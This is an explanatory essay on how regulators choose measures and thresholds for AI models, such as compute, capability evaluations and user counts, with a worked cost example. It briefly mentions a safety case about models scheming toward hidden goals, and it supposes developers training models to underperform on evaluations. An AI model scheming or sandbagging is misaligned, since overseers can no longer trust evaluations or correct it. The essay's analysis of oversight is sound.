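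Finally, people design around thresholds, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20 chips. Heim and Koessler distinguish such evasion from ordinary progress in algorithms, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute whether or not they want to avoid a law. Both cause thresholds to miss cases, but they need different remedies. A regulator can respond to better algorithms by lowering a compute threshold. Lowering the limit on processing performance would not have addressed the H20's fast memory, so the government had to start measuring memory as well.

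### Mismatches that did little harm

Several measures were wrong about a model or a company but did little damage, because they were used only as filters. For example, training compute ranks Falcon 180B above Llama 3 8B, which is the better model, but both are far below the EU threshold, so the error doesn't affect how the threshold classifies them. METR's time horizon was unusable for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR based its judgement on other evidence.

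The EU's Digital Services Act, which Heim and Koessler cite as a precedent, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. A platform with 46 million users is not necessarily more harmful than one with 44 million. The Act uses the user count to select which platforms must look for risks, and those platforms then have to identify the risks in their assessments.

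The 2022 chip limits had no such second stage, so errors in the measure became errors in the outcome.

A filter makes false alarms cheaper but doesn't help with missed cases. Nobody has to take a second look at DeepSeek-V3, for example.

### A procedure for choosing a measure

A regulator, company or investor can choose a measure in seven steps:

1. Name the decision and its options.
2. Establish who decides, when, and with what information.
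3. Put a price on false alarms and missed cases.
4. List the candidate measures.
5. Check when each becomes available, what it costs, who can verify it and how easily people can game it.
6. Decide whether the measure will be a filter or a verdict.
7. Set a review date.

### The decision and the decision-maker

Heim and Koessler give policymakers five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, where to put the threshold, and what to require of the models above it. They call the questions interdependent. Although the requirements come last on the list, they are best settled early because they determine how serious each error is.

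It can be hard to tell what an evaluation was for. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) claiming that its models were not able to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the company's documents did not make clear whether it had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as research. Without knowing that, a reviewer can't judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

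A company can do more than release a model or withhold it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a result above the threshold could oblige a company to inform its board, notify a regulator that may veto the release, or run more thorough tests, possibly with outsiders. An option that takes little effort and is easy to reverse needs much weaker evidence.

The best measure also depends on who is making the decision. Before release, a company can test a version of its own model that has no safeguards. A regulator may see only what the company reports, and an investor may see only what it publishes.

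### The price of each error

The harms of a false alarm include compliance work, delays and the loss of useful products, while a missed case allows harm that the duties would have prevented. Both need to be measured in the same unit, though it doesn't have to be money. Koessler and colleagues note that a common unit, such as expected deaths, also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently.

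To set an acceptable level of risk, the decision-maker has to make value judgements about how to weigh a model's benefits against its possible harms, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set this level. A company that sets it alone has a conflict of interest.

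Rough prices are often enough, because the choice depends mainly on their ratio. If duties would prevent all of the harm and cost society something only when they are unnecessary, they are worth imposing on a model when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Duties are worthwhile when p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above F ÷ (M + F), where M is the cost of a missed case and F is the cost of a false alarm. If a missed case costs 100 and a false alarm 5, the threshold is about 4.8 per cent (5 ÷ 105). It is the same if the costs are 2,000 and 100, because only their ratio matters.

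### Comparing candidate measures

Heim and Koessler ranked 11 possible measures for regulating general-purpose models. The table gives their ratings for six of them.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training | Ease of outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | low to medium | high | medium | yes | high |
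| Training compute | medium | high | high | yes | high |
| Effective compute | medium to high | medium | medium | no | medium |
| Capability evaluations | medium to high | medium | low to medium | no | medium |
| Number of users | high for some risks, low for others | high | high | no | medium |
| Risk estimates | high | low | medium | yes | medium |

*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method needs a quarter as much computation to reach the same performance, a model trained with it on 10<sup>25</sup> operations has an effective compute of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, relative to the old method. Using effective compute would correct one of the main weaknesses of a fixed compute threshold. But the adjustment depends on which performance test the regulator uses, and Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation until researchers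 agree on a standard.

Training compute is the only one of the 11 measures rated high for all three of ease of measurement, difficulty of evasion and outside verification, but its correlation with risk is rated only medium. The two researchers made these ratings in 2024 as a first attempt, and some are debatable. For example, the "high" for difficulty of evasion seems generous, because companies can now get more of a model's ability from distillation, which the EU's compute count partly leaves out.

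*The California Report* takes nearly the opposite view on verification. Outsiders may be able to repeat a test of a model, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's chips. Which view is right depends on what the person checking has access to. A cloud company can count a customer's chips. Anyone who downloads a model can test it but can't work out from the download alone how much data its developer used.

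Some outside check is important for any measure. *The California Report* cites an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance".

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) commented on a draft of the California document. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues recommend that definitions track risk, resist evasion, and be clear and flexible. These aims can conflict. A fixed number is clear but becomes outdated. Replacing it with a phrase such as "the most advanced models" keeps the definition current but leaves companies unsure whether it covers them.

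A measure that works for one group of models may fail for another. Newsom objected that small, specialised models can be dangerous, which seems to support lower compute thresholds in fields such as biology. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this would work for specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shape of proteins. Such tools need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many developers. Data quality also matters much more for these tools, and researchers have less evidence that their abilities grow predictably with compute. A list of dangerous functions might be a better filter for them.

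### Filter or verdict

Heim and Koessler argue that, all else being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold that covers fewer models. A regulator can set the threshold above the largest training runs so far, at the level of the leading models, or below that level. They place the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations above the largest runs as of 2024, and the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> at the level of the leading models. A threshold below that level gives a margin of safety if nobody yet knows what existing models can do, but it burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

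A filter needs a second measure that is closer to what the decision-maker cares about. This could be a capability evaluation for finding the most capable models, or the number of users for finding the most widely used ones. The second measure can require much more work per model because far fewer models reach it.

A crude measure can occasionally be enough to settle a decision on its own. For example, Heim and Koessler support using computing capacity to decide which cloud companies must check their customers' identity. The rule would affect only a handful of large companies that can easily afford the checks, so applying it to one unnecessarily would do little harm.

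### The review date

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, so LawAI treats quick and regular updating as a core part of the design. Heim and Koessler thought officials should have examined the American compute threshold at least every couple of months. *The California Report* adds that a regulator should be able to replace the measure itself as well as change the number. For example, raising or lowering the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold would still leave out computation at inference.

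The review should identify what has changed. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to catch a particular danger. Cheaper chips only let more companies reach the threshold, so raising it in response means accepting more risk in exchange for less regulation. Better defences against attacks are a reason to raise the threshold, and in that case raising it doesn't mean accepting more risk.

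Setting a review date doesn't guarantee a change. California's yearly review of its definitions leads only to recommendations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. The European Commission has not yet used its power to amend the compute threshold.

It therefore helps to decide in advance what happens if nobody acts. A law about the most advanced models could use a threshold that moves automatically with the largest training run. A law about a fixed danger would be safer if exemptions expired unless the regulator renewed them.

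### The value of information

Better measures usually cost more, and the extra accuracy is not always worth paying for. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) shows how to calculate what information is worth. In its example, a construction company is bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and could pay to learn the lowest competing bid. If the company would make the same bid whatever it learned, the information is worth nothing to it.

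The same applies to any measure. It is worth paying for only if at least one possible result would change the choice. Its value is:

Value = expected cost of the best choice without the measure − expected cost of the best choice with it

The second cost is an average over the measure's possible results, not counting its price. The measure is worth using if its value is greater than its price, including the cost of any delay.

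Results also have no value if nobody can act on them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines a company that received findings about its AI agents every two weeks but changed the version in use only three times in five months. This suggests that the company was limited more by its capacity to make repairs than by a lack of information, although saving up changes for a few large releases would produce the same pattern. In either case, weekly findings would probably have added little.

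### A worked example

Suppose a regulator has to decide which of 100 new models should have safety duties. Ten of them are dangerous, but the regulator doesn't know which. It has two measures:

- A compute filter is free. It catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 40 per cent of the others.
- A capability evaluation costs 2 units per model. It catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

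The two measures err independently, so a model that one misclassifies is no more likely to be misclassified by the other. Duties prevent all harm from a dangerous model. A missed case counts as a loss of 100 units and a false alarm as a loss of 5. The results below are averages, so some include fractions of a model.

1. With the **filter alone**, the regulator misses one dangerous model and burdens 36 harmless ones. The total cost is 100 + (36 × 5) = 280.
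2. If it **evaluates every model**, it pays 200 for the tests, misses one dangerous model and burdens 4.5 harmless ones. The total is 200 + 100 + (4.5 × 5) = 322.5.
3. If it **filters and then evaluates** the flagged models, it tests 45 models for 90 units. The filter misses one dangerous model and the evaluation misses another 0.9. Only 1.8 harmless models get duties, so the total is 90 + (1.9 × 100) + (1.8 × 5) = 289.
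4. **Duties for all** need no measurement and miss nothing, but burden 90 harmless models. The total is 90 × 5 = 450.

Having no duties at all would cost 1,000. The next table repeats the calculation for other prices, with the cheapest option in bold.

| Cost of a missed case | Cost of a false alarm | Filter alone | Evaluate all | Filter, then evaluate | Duties for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
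| 100 | 5 | **280** | 322.5 | 289 | 450 |
| 100 | 10 | 460 | 345 | **298** | 900 |
| 500 | 10 | 860 | **745** | 1,058 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,360 | 1,245 | 2,008 | **900** |

A different option is cheapest in every row, although the models and the measures are the same throughout.

In the first row, evaluating the flagged models reduces the cost of errors by 81 units, or 1.80 per model tested. This is slightly less than the price of 2, so the evaluation isn't worth buying. When false alarms cost 10, the saving rises to 5.60 per model, and the evaluation is clearly worth buying.

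When a missed case costs 500 units, filtering first loses more than it saves. Duties then apply to a dangerous model only if both the filter and the test catch it, so 1.9 dangerous models escape instead of one. The extra 0.9 costs 450 units, while the regulator saves 110 on tests.

In the last row, neither measure is worth using by itself, because the result can't change the regulator's choice. At these prices, duties are worthwhile for any model with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous (10 ÷ 1,010). One of the 55 models that pass the filter is dangerous (1.8 per cent), as is one of the 86.5 that pass the evaluation (1.2 per cent). Both rates are above the threshold, so the regulator should impose duties even on models with a good result.

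Using the two measures together can change the choice. The regulator could impose duties on every model that the filter flags and evaluate only the other 55. A dangerous model would then escape only if both measures missed it, which would happen to only 0.1 of them. This option costs 597 units in the last row, compared with 900 for imposing duties on everyone, and 547 in the third row, which is less than evaluating every model. In the first two rows it costs 313.5 and 507, more than the best option in the table.

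The usual order, in which a filter selects models for testing, therefore suits situations where false alarms are the main problem. If missed cases are much worse than false alarms, it can be better to test the models that the filter would let through.

### What the example leaves out

The errors of real measures may not be independent. A developer that keeps its training compute low to avoid the filter may also train its model to do badly in the evaluation. If the evaluation missed every dangerous model that the filter missed, evaluating the 55 models that passed the filter would cost 1,497 units in the last row, and duties for all would again be the cheapest option. The evaluation would be worth using there only if it caught at least 60 per cent of the dangerous models that the filter missed.

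Once a measure has consequences, developers can also change how well it works. Suppose some of them learn to avoid the filter, so that it catches only 70 per cent of the dangerous models. In the first row, the filter alone would then cost 480 units instead of 280, which is worse than duties for all, and evaluating every model would be the best choice.

The number of dangerous models matters just as much. If only one of the 100 were dangerous, having no duties would lead to a loss of 100 units in the second row, and no option in the table would have a smaller loss. The example also assumes that all dangerous models are equally harmful and that duties always work. If duties prevented only half of the harm, a missed case would in effect add half as much to the loss.

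A regulator would not know most of these numbers. It can estimate how many dangerous models the filter misses by evaluating a random sample of those that pass. But with one dangerous model among 55, a sample of ten would include it only 18 per cent of the time, so the regulator would have to combine several years of results, and developers may have changed their methods by then. Errors in the evaluation itself are even harder to find, because the regulator has no better test to compare it with and may learn of a missed model only after someone has used it to cause harm.
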